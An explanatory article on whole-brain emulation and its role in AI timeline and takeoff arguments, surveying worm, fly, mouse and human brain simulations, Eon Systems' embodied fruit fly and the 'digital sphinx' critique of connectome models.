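# Whole-Brain Emulation, Brain Simulation and Animal Analogies in Arguments about AI Timelines and Risk

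## How brain emulation enters arguments about AI

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer model would reproduce a brain's causal workings, not only its outputs, at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet built a complete emulation, even of a worm. The idea comes from neuroscience, but it also appears in arguments about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and how dangerous its arrival will be. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasters call their estimates of its arrival date "AI timelines" and the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "takeoff".

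Behind both terms is the worry that very capable systems could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or by pursuing aims their makers never intended. Timelines determine how long there is to prepare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, institutions would have to speed up much of their preparation radically, or events would overtake it. The speed of takeoff determines how long people have to notice that a system is going wrong and correct it.

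### Recording, mapping and modelling a brain

A brain is a network of cells called neurons, which signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Incoming signals cause a neuron to take in positive ions, and the cell fires once its voltage reaches about −55 millivolts, according to the Dana Foundation. The pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down a fibre called the axon. At the axon's end, it triggers the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a small gap, the synapse, and attach to receptors on the branches of the next neuron. The primer *How Neurons Communicate* lists among the field's basic facts that changes in a synapse's activity can enhance or reduce its function. Lasting changes in the strength or number of synapses are called plasticity, and brains learn through them. Chemical signals such as dopamine also change how whole circuits respond,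 for example with hunger or arousal, a process called neuromodulation.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly 140,000, a mouse some 70 million and a person about 86 billion, according to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay on what emulating a human brain would require. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, divides brain emulation into three tasks.

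One approach is to record which neurons fire in a living brain, when, and in response to what. Electrodes can detect individual spikes but reach at most a few thousand cells. Microscopes can record up to about a million cells at once if experimenters first make the neurons produce a protein that glows when they are active, but in many kinds of neuron the glow changes too slowly to separate single spikes. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously. In the worm, the best recordings cover about half.

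Researchers can also map a brain's wiring, though this destroys the brain. They preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

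The remaining task is to build a working model from the two kinds of data. A modeller gives each neuron an equation and each synapse a strength, connects them according to the connectome, and adjusts the free parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. One popular equation is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold. More elaborate equations track the separate channels through which ions cross the cell's membrane. Many models keep every synaptic strength constant, and these frozen-weights models can react but cannot learn. Modellers may also build an embodied model by connecting the model to a simulated body, whose movements change its next sensory input.

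Knowing how a brain is wired is not enough to predict how it behaves. Electron microscope images show where two neurons touch but little about which transmitters and receptors they use, so the strength of the connection can only be determined through recordings or interventions. Schons therefore identifies data, rather than computing power, as the bottleneck. A single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has, yet there is still no faithful model of the worm.

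### Emulation and simulation

The modern programme dates from a May 2007 workshop held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. Science fiction and a few earlier studies had already explored "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the workshop's material into a technical roadmap, with requirements, milestones and a list of the assumptions that could turn out false.

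The assumption most relevant to AI is that builders could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a sufficiently detailed database of its parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Intelligence would then emerge from the parts, whether or not the builders knew why. Sandberg and Bostrom add that builders would still need enough theory to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

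Sandberg and Bostrom also assume that below some level of detail, the particulars stop affecting the behaviour of the whole, which they call scale separation. Computers have such a level, since one can reproduce a machine's logic without reproducing its electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains also lack one, they concede, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally placed the necessary level of detail between networks of spiking neurons and the chemical contents of individual cells, though a few wanted more detail and a few thought less would do.

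The roadmap also distinguished simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which mimics the internal causes that produce them. In the strict version, a system has an internal state *x* that changes by the rule *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and it produces the output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states, so that the match does not come from a convenient choice of *G*. Real brains probably can't be emulated in this strict sense, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and small initial differences then grow without limit. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest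 a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary model fails because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages.

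The same gap exists for any model built only to match output. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on training artificial neural networks on vast amounts of brain data, hoping that the models will keep improving with scale as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026. In a published exchange that November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity well also helps to explain the brain, and whether an explanation has to include the body. Such a network could predict a mouse's neural responses very accurately without working the way a mouse's brain does. It would then be an excellent brain simulation (a computer model of neural activity) but not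 an emulation.

Because the line is hard to draw in practice, Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including wiring accuracy, range of cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation. They call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. A model that meets their minimum is only a candidate emulation, because how closely it matches the living animal is measured separately.

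### Four routes from brains to AI

Developers built the leading AI systems of late 2026 by training large artificial neural networks on huge quantities of text and other data, not by copying brains. The units in these networks resemble neurons only loosely. Schons compares the result to an aeroplane, which flies with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers. Three such systems (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) were capable enough to do the primary drafting of Sarma and colleagues' study of AGI forecasting, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Developers have released stronger models since.

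Brains still enter the debate about AI, and they do so in four ways that call for very different amounts of neuroscience.

Emulation might itself be a route to AGI. A faithful model of a human brain would have human abilities, and one of the roadmap's criteria of success is an emulation that could perform all the tasks of a normal human job. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over ordinary AI research because its goal was well defined, whereas AI research in 2008 had no clear measure of its distance from success. If this route is sound, AGI would still arrive even if machine learning stalled, once scanning, data and computers were good enough, without anyone having discovered how intelligence works. But this would only change AI timelines if emulation came before AGI built by other means, which looks unlikely. Sandberg and Bostrom already listed AI among the technologies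 that might overtake emulation. The expectation in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, is that emulations will come in the distant future or after AGI, if they come at all. Even Schons, who is hopeful, speaks of decades.

A second use of the brain is to estimate how powerful a computer AGI needs, which doesn't require emulation. The amount of computation the brain performs might indicate this, and it is usually expressed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of when hardware would equal the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. The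 software condition is important because the largest supercomputers of 2020 already exceeded that figure by a factor of several hundred, and they were not AGI.

Later forecasts therefore estimated how much computation it takes to train a system of that size, not just run it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) did this for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology, such as the brain's computation, that a forecaster uses to guess how much computation AGI needs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, says the framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress. If the anchor is sound, a forecaster can estimate timelines from the price of computation, the money available and the efficiency of training methods, without knowing how AGI will work. Faster growth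 in spending on chips would then bring AGI closer even without progress in neuroscience.

AI developers might also borrow ideas from brains, which have evolved ways of learning and acting on very little energy. According to the 2008 roadmap, partial results should be useful for pattern recognition and AI, and Schons likens emulations to a scientific instrument for studying nature's computational solutions. On this view, a complete emulation may never matter for timelines, but a single borrowed mechanism, such as a more efficient learning rule, could shorten them abruptly. A forecaster who watched only computing power would miss it. But nobody knows how many such ideas AI still lacks, or whether its developers will find them sooner by other means. In the brain models that The Transmitter describes, ideas move from AI to neuroscience instead.

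Some researchers are interested in these ideas for safety reasons. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like our own would be easier to align with human values. Schons took up the subject largely for that reason but has become less certain of it, given the pace of AI development.

The last use is by analogy and requires no brain model. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looked for evidence on this in human ancestry. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', and the fossil record shows no sign that each improvement in our ancestors' brains took evolution ten times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky infers that the returns on better minds did not fall steeply as humans evolved, and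 that an AI able to use its gains to improve its own design could advance much faster than evolution did. Yudkowsky says the size ratio matters little to the argument, because most of the difference between the two species probably lies in how their brains work rather than in their size.

If the analogy holds, it barely changes the expected date of AGI, but it implies that the changes afterwards would take less time. A forecast of several more decades before AGI would then be less reassuring than it seems, because most of the change could happen in a short period at the end. In the rival picture that Yudkowsky compares it with, AI is one part of a large economy and adds to growth gradually. The upheaval would still be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react.

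## What simulations of worm, fly, mouse and human brains have reproduced

The brain models that researchers have already built and run are the most direct evidence of how near emulation is. They differ so much in size, detail and accuracy that comparing them requires a common standard, such as the seven scales of Zanichelli and colleagues. The wiring scale runs from random connections, through connections drawn from statistical rules, to a complete, verified connectome. The neuron scale ranks leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are single points, below neurons divided into compartments that represent their branches. A model reaches the top of the plasticity scale only if its connections can grow and disappear, and the top of the neuromodulation scale only if several chemical systems influence one another. The other three scales cover the share of the animal's neurons included, the variety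 of cell types and the resolution in time.

Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. A "minimal brain emulation" must reach a set level on these scales. Schons, who co-wrote the survey, gives a shorter list of what any emulation must include: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has all of these.

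### The worm

*C. elegans* ought to be the easiest case because it has only 302 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring. The map listed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. It combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male.

OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the worm from its ion channels to its moving body. The modellers had the wiring diagram, but electrical recordings existed for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so they inferred many values from related channels in other species. In the version the project described in 2018, signals passed from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. The virtual worm could crawl, but it could not yet follow a chemical trail, seek out a preferred temperature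 or learn, all of which real worms do.

BAAIWorm simulates the feedback between a worm's brain, body and surroundings. Lei Ma's team published it in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The model has 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, chosen for their roles in sensing and movement. Each neuron is divided into many small compartments, and the model as a whole includes 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and modelled the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions.

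At that point the network had a realistic structure but not realistic activity. According to the passage of the paper reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, the team then used optimisation to set each connection's strength and whether it excites or inhibits. Afterwards the correlations between the model's neurons came close to those recorded in living worms, and the virtual worm moved towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Removing the synapses or the neurons' branches impaired its forward movement, so the behaviour depended on the network. But the result is weak evidence that the model works as a worm does, because the team tuned the connections to produce lifelike activity and other settings might have done so equally well.

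The 1986 map has not led to a faithful simulation of the worm, partly because much of the worm's signalling bypasses its synapses. In 2023 Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons by activating neurons with light while recording from the others. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 signalling molecules called neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation of the worm accounts for them.

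The recordings that might supply the missing values are hard to make. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body bends into shapes that no tracking software can follow, Schons writes. The best recordings cover about half of the neurons in worms that are held still, and less than a third in worms that move freely. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can also vary between worms, so a connectome from one worm and recordings from another describe somewhat different circuits. According to The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, a whole-worm model would require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, and data from many animals.

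A 2024 study by Simeon and colleagues gives a sense of how much data is lacking. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' next activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. The rate at which errors shrank as the training data grew suggests that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the resulting network would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

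### The fruit fly

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet researchers have tested the best-known fly model more thoroughly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled the 127,400 neurons that had passed proofreading in FlyWire, a connectome of the adult fly brain. They treated all of them as identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

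The neuron's voltage *v* rests at −52 millivolts. With time in milliseconds, it changes according to d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20, where *g* is the neuron's input. The input fades according to d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5, and without it the voltage drifts back to rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and does not respond to any input for 2.2 milliseconds.

A spike reaches the next neuron after 1.8 milliseconds and changes that neuron's *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse the connectome shows between the two. The change is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, which the team inferred from machine-learning predictions of the neuron's transmitter. A single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 or more synapses, so most connections help make a neuron fire only when several inputs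 coincide.

The team fitted only the 0.275 millivolts and took the other constants from earlier experiments and models. They chose 0.275 millivolts so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ.

To simulate a taste of sugar, the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at random times at a chosen average rate, and let the activity spread through the brain for one simulated second. They repeated each experiment 30 times. At 10 spikes per second 45 neurons responded, and at 200 spikes per second 455 did. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one run out of 100 when the team shuffled the strengths at random. The result therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring, not just on the size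 of the network.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond and that eight could activate MN9. It did less well at identifying the neurons that feeding requires, finding three of the five known from experiments.

The team also tested new predictions on living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of those caused it. Four of the other 95 types also caused movement, though the model had predicted none would. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, would suppress feeding, contradicting the then-accepted view that linked them to attraction to mild salt. When the team activated these neurons, flies were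 less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar, as predicted.

Grooming provided an independent check because it uses other neurons and the team had not fitted the model to it. When they stimulated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, the model identified the types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming. Two groups of these touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would activate the cell, although someone with only the wiring diagram might expect both to. Imaging in real flies confirmed the prediction.

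Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91 per cent were correct. That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because most of the types in the test of 106 produced no movement. Guessing "no movement" every time in that test would have been right 87 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for the model. Without that test, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84 per cent. Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, says the model predicts motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy, in a statement quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. This matches the result for the test of 106 types but not for the full set.

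The model's errors follow from what it leaves out. All its neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting one usually changes nothing, and the model made wrong predictions about some neurons that work by inhibition. It also missed the importance of Usnea, a neuron that flies need for normal feeding. Further experiments suggested that Usnea relies on neuropeptides, which the model lacks. When the team changed one assumption, treating the transmitter glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

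Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong and that only broad differences between conditions are meaningful. The model does not include hunger, and its connections never change. Its output is the firing of a motor neuron, and it has no body to move, though later models have added one. Within those limits, it is good evidence that wiring and transmitter type carry much of the information needed to predict a short path from sense to muscle. It provides little evidence about behaviour that depends on an animal's past or current state. As of late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its natural background level.

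Researchers studying larval zebrafish have the opposite problem. The larva is transparent, so microscopes can film more than 70,000 of its roughly 100,000 neurons at once, about once per second, but proofreaders have not finished a connectome. A model trained on two hours of such film from one fish could predict the brain's activity a moment ahead, but it did worse over longer periods, and adding data from two other fish did not help. The team that made the film expects to publish a connectome of the same fish. Modellers would then have both the wiring and the activity of nearly all of one vertebrate's brain. They do not yet have both from a single worm or fly.

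### The cortex of cats, rats and mice

Mammalian brains are too large for anyone to have mapped one completely, so modellers have had to choose between scale and detail. A public dispute over that choice began in November 2009, when a team at IBM announced a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons and nearly nine trillion synapses and compared its scale to that of a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, called the claim a hoax. He objected that IBM had modelled neurons as points, without the branches and ion channels that determine how real neurons respond. The simulation matched a cat's cortex in size but did not reproduce any of a cat's behaviour.

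A 2024 model from Blue Brain covers part of a rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. No connectome of that region existed, so the software placed copies of reconstructed neurons in a virtual block of tissue, joined them where their branches came close, and then removed connections until their density matched measurements. The model's spontaneous activity and its response to a simulated touch of the whiskers resembled those of living cortex. Switching off selected neurons reproduced the results of similar experiments on animals.

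The match is less convincing than it sounds. Whisker signals go mainly to an area that the model was not meant to represent. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac has objected that the model's wiring is only statistically realistic. Different combinations of neuron and synapse settings can also produce the same overall activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism.

In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, published a model of the mouse's visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. They adjusted the connections until the firing resembled recordings, and independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about the wiring. But a 2023 study found that the model did not match a different measurement, the pattern of electrical currents in the tissue. The researchers had to change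 connection strengths and add feedback connections to improve the fit.

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented the largest detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex so far, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the partners. The model gave each neuron a branching shape divided into many compartments. Fugaku took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity (Liarokapis, *Simulation of How Brain Works*, 2025).

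The project therefore combined the scale IBM had sought with the detail Markram had demanded, at least for the cortex, which holds only about an eighth of the mouse's neurons. The team has shown the simulated cortex at rest, in a video that the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He presented the simulation as a test of technical feasibility and thought that computers could now simulate a monkey's brain too, but said that making the simulations realistic would take much more experimental data.

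### Human-scale simulations

Markram's larger goal was to simulate a human brain, which he suggested in 2009 could be done in ten years. He helped found the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with brain simulation among its main aims. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its scientific focus and management, and after a reorganisation it concentrated more on shared tools and data. It ended in 2023 without a neuron-by-neuron model of the human brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, describe the project's aim as building a digital infrastructure for neuroscience. They note that simulators of the kind it supported have been useful for modelling local circuits and networks of several brain regions.

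Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the number in a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times per second, and almost 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times per second.

The team inferred the wiring from MRI scans of one of its members. The scans divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing millions of neurons. The team set the number of model neurons in each cube according to its volume of grey matter. They estimated the probability that neurons in one cube connect to those in another from a second type of scan, which tracks how water diffuses along nerve fibres. Such scans cannot show in which direction a fibre carries signals. The team assumed that all long-distance connections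 excite their targets, and gave each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs, although real ones can have as many as 10,000.

They then adjusted the synapses until the model reproduced the author's functional MRI signal, which reflects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. At rest, the correlation between the model and the scan reached 0.93. The author also did a task, looking at pictures and rating how pleasant they were. To simulate this, the team forced the model's visual input region to follow the author's scan and let the activity spread from there. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53, and in the regions beneath the cortex it was 0.37. A statistical formula trained on the author's real brain activity could predict the ratings moderately well from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.58.

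The model received a signal reconstructed from the brain activity of someone already looking at the picture, not the picture itself, and a separate formula produced the ratings. These results therefore do not show that the model can judge a picture. The resting result is not independent evidence, because the team had tuned the model to match the resting signal.

To keep the tuning manageable, Lu and colleagues tuned a smaller network of 200 million neurons and then used the same settings for larger ones. The larger networks gave highly consistent MRI signals, so the number of neurons made little difference to them. Because a network 430 times smaller gives nearly the same result, this test cannot show that the 86 billion simulated neurons do what those in a human brain do.

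### Neuron counts and the limits of recording

The following comparison uses three of the seven scales and lists the models by size.

| Model | Neurons | Wiring | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | Connectome, with strengths and signs fitted | Many compartments |
| Shiu and colleagues (fly) | 127,400 | Connectome, with one fitted constant | Points |
| Blue Brain (part of rat cortex) | 4.2 million | Inferred from where branches come close | Many compartments |
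| Lu and colleagues (human) | 86 billion | Inferred from one person's scans | Points |

The human model has by far the most neurons but is based on the least direct information about how they connect. The number of simulated neurons mostly reflects how much computer memory a team could obtain, so a forecaster who plotted only that number over time would wrongly conclude that human emulation had nearly arrived. The fly model has about 700,000 times fewer neurons, yet it made specific predictions about individual cell types that experimenters could check and sometimes refute. Nobody can test the human model this way because no one knows what the corresponding neurons in the author's brain were doing.

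Better scanners may one day provide the wiring, but recording the activity looks harder. Even the recording of a million mouse neurons covered only about one per cent of the brain and measured each cell twice per second. Schons estimates that a complete recording would require 14 billion measurements per second, about 7,000 times as many. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In people, surgeons have recorded from about 100 neurons at once with a single fine probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

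If so, anyone emulating a mouse or human brain will have to infer what most neurons do from their shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning to do this in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity and check one against the other. A May 2026 Allen Institute article reports an estimate that full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains could take three to eight years. For the mouse, it lists only models of particular brain regions.

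## Fruit fly models with virtual bodies and the worm-brain test

In March 2026 Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Shiu is now head of engineering, released a video of Shiu and colleagues' fly model connected to a virtual body. The fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean off dust, walks on and begins to eat. Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly.

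If that were right, it would be the first successful whole-brain emulation of any animal. The video alone can't establish this, because a virtual fly may move realistically for reasons that have little to do with its simulated brain. About two weeks later, a team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by making a virtual fly walk with a model of a worm's nervous system.

### How Eon's fly works

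Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop with four steps. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates particular sensory neurons in the brain model. The model then computes how that activity spreads. A few output neurons set simple commands, such as how fast to walk and how sharply to turn. Separate programs called controllers convert these commands into joint movements, which change what the fly senses next. The brain and body models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours.

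The body is NeuroMechFly, another team's model of a fly with 87 independent joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan. It runs in a physics simulator that calculates forces and contacts. Eon also added a published model of the fly's motion vision, but calls the model's signals somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

Each behaviour depends on a handful of output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering. Another type, oDN1, controls forward speed, and another group makes the fly start grooming its antennae. The motor neuron MN9 starts feeding, as it did in the model without a body. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which recruit one another.

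The connectome therefore supplies only the middle of the loop, determining which output neurons respond when a given sensory neuron fires. Eon's team chose the input and output neurons based on earlier experiments, and set by hand how strongly each stimulus drives the brain and each output neuron affects the body. The leg movements come from controllers that Eon adapted from NeuroMechFly, which were trained to imitate how real flies walk. The connectome could not have supplied these movements because it covers the brain but not the nerve cord or muscles.

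Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies that the fly would walk just as realistically if a person worked the controls. A reader of The Innermost Loop, the newsletter in which Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross made the announcement, raised this objection, writing that the brain model sends out little more than "turn" and "speed up or slow down" and that oscillators outside it generate the steps.

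Reports disagree about how Eon trained the system. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* says that the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Eon's own account describes controllers that learned by imitation and links to the brain that the team set by hand. It mentions reinforcement learning as another way to set those links, and as the method behind a different fly body that Eon did not use. The confusion may come from the body software, since *NeuroMechFly v2* (2024) describes a demonstration controller trained with reinforcement learning. Eon's account is more direct and more detailed, so imitation is more likely. Outsiders could not check Eon's account when the company announced the system, because it had not released the code that joins brain to body, according to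 The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

### The upload claim and Eon's own caveats

*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg attributed the accuracy to just four ingredients: the graph of connections, the number of synapses in each connection, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The figure matches the share of testable predictions the model got right in 2024, before it had a body. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the embodied fly, so the 91 per cent does not measure how well it walks or finds food.

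Wissner-Gross went further and wrote, in the text that Human Progress reprinted, that "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviours. This claim has some basis for feeding and grooming, because the model had already linked the right sensory neurons to the right outputs, but it is misleading for leg movements.

Andregg said in the announcement that the team could not trace the actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the model could not form long-term memories. Two days later Eon published a much longer list of limits. The model simplifies its neurons and synapses, includes only a few of the fly's senses and produces a handful of behaviours. It largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Looming objects activate escape neurons in the brain model, but Eon had not yet connected escape to the body. The company also cautioned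 against treating the results as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of an animal's behaviour.

Shiu told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. "Embodied model" fits the evidence because Eon's addition to the 2024 work was the return path from body to brain, which lets one action alter the stimulus for the next.

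### The digital sphinx

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues began their own experiment in December 2025, before Eon's video. Eon had approached Brunton and John Tuthill, another investigator, about a collaboration early that year, but they did not end up collaborating. Brunton's team called its creation a digital sphinx, after the mythical animal with parts from different species. eLife published *The digital sphinx* (2026) in August with three anonymous reviews.

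The sphinx has a fly's body and a network built from the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. An artificial neural network connects the two. One part converts the fly's sensory signals into input for the worm neurons, and the other converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Brunton's team kept the worm network's parameters fixed and trained only the artificial network, using deep reinforcement learning to adjust it until the virtual legs reproduced a set of target walking movements.

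The sphinx learned to walk realistically. Worms have no legs and crawl by bending their bodies, so the worm's wiring can't contain the pattern a fly uses to coordinate its six legs. That pattern must have come from the trained network.

Suppose another team puts a fly connectome in the same position, trains the same kind of network around it and gets a walking fly. We would expect that result if the brain model were faithful, but the sphinx shows that we should also expect it if the model were badly wrong. Because the result is about equally likely either way, lifelike walking is hardly evidence of a faithful brain model when a flexible, trained component sits between the model and the body.

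The sphinx is a weaker argument against Eon's fly in particular. Eon says it did not train a network to translate the brain's output, so its fly is built differently from the sphinx. The first eLife reviewer noted that Brunton's team had to argue against "an undefined target", because Eon had published neither a paper nor its code. The experiment also does not undermine the 2024 brain model, because Shiu and colleagues tested that model's predictions about individual cells on living flies.

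Two of the reviewers doubted that the worm network was as irrelevant as the experiment's design implies. A worm bends rhythmically as it crawls, and walking is also rhythmic, so training may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and converted it into steps. If so, the worm's wiring did contribute something. The third reviewer also suspected that the result might not extend to other behaviours. Many different circuits can oscillate, but it might be harder to get a worm's brain to navigate by sight or to reproduce the function of the ring of neurons that a fly uses to track its heading.

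That reviewer also raised a harder problem, which is how to tell whether a trained model is meaningful. Brunton's team knew their model was wrong because they had built it to be wrong. The paper offers no test they could have applied to the trained model if they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly. The second reviewer suggested checking whether the solution uses only a few neurons, as a real circuit might, but this is a guess.

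The first reviewer thought that the warning should cover every model with many fitted parameters, not only those trained with reinforcement learning. That would include BAAIWorm, whose makers tuned its connections. The reviewer also pointed out that copying a short stretch of movement may be a simple task, and that much of the literature doesn't check whether a model's success depends on its biological data.

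### Rewired connectomes as a control

The obvious check is to replace the connectome with a random network and repeat the experiment. Brunton and colleagues expected a random network to do equally well in the sphinx, because all the learning happens outside the worm's wiring. They compared the arrangement to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network turns its input into many different signals and a trained output layer combines those signals into a useful output. But they had not run this test in the version that eLife published, and the first reviewer asked them to.

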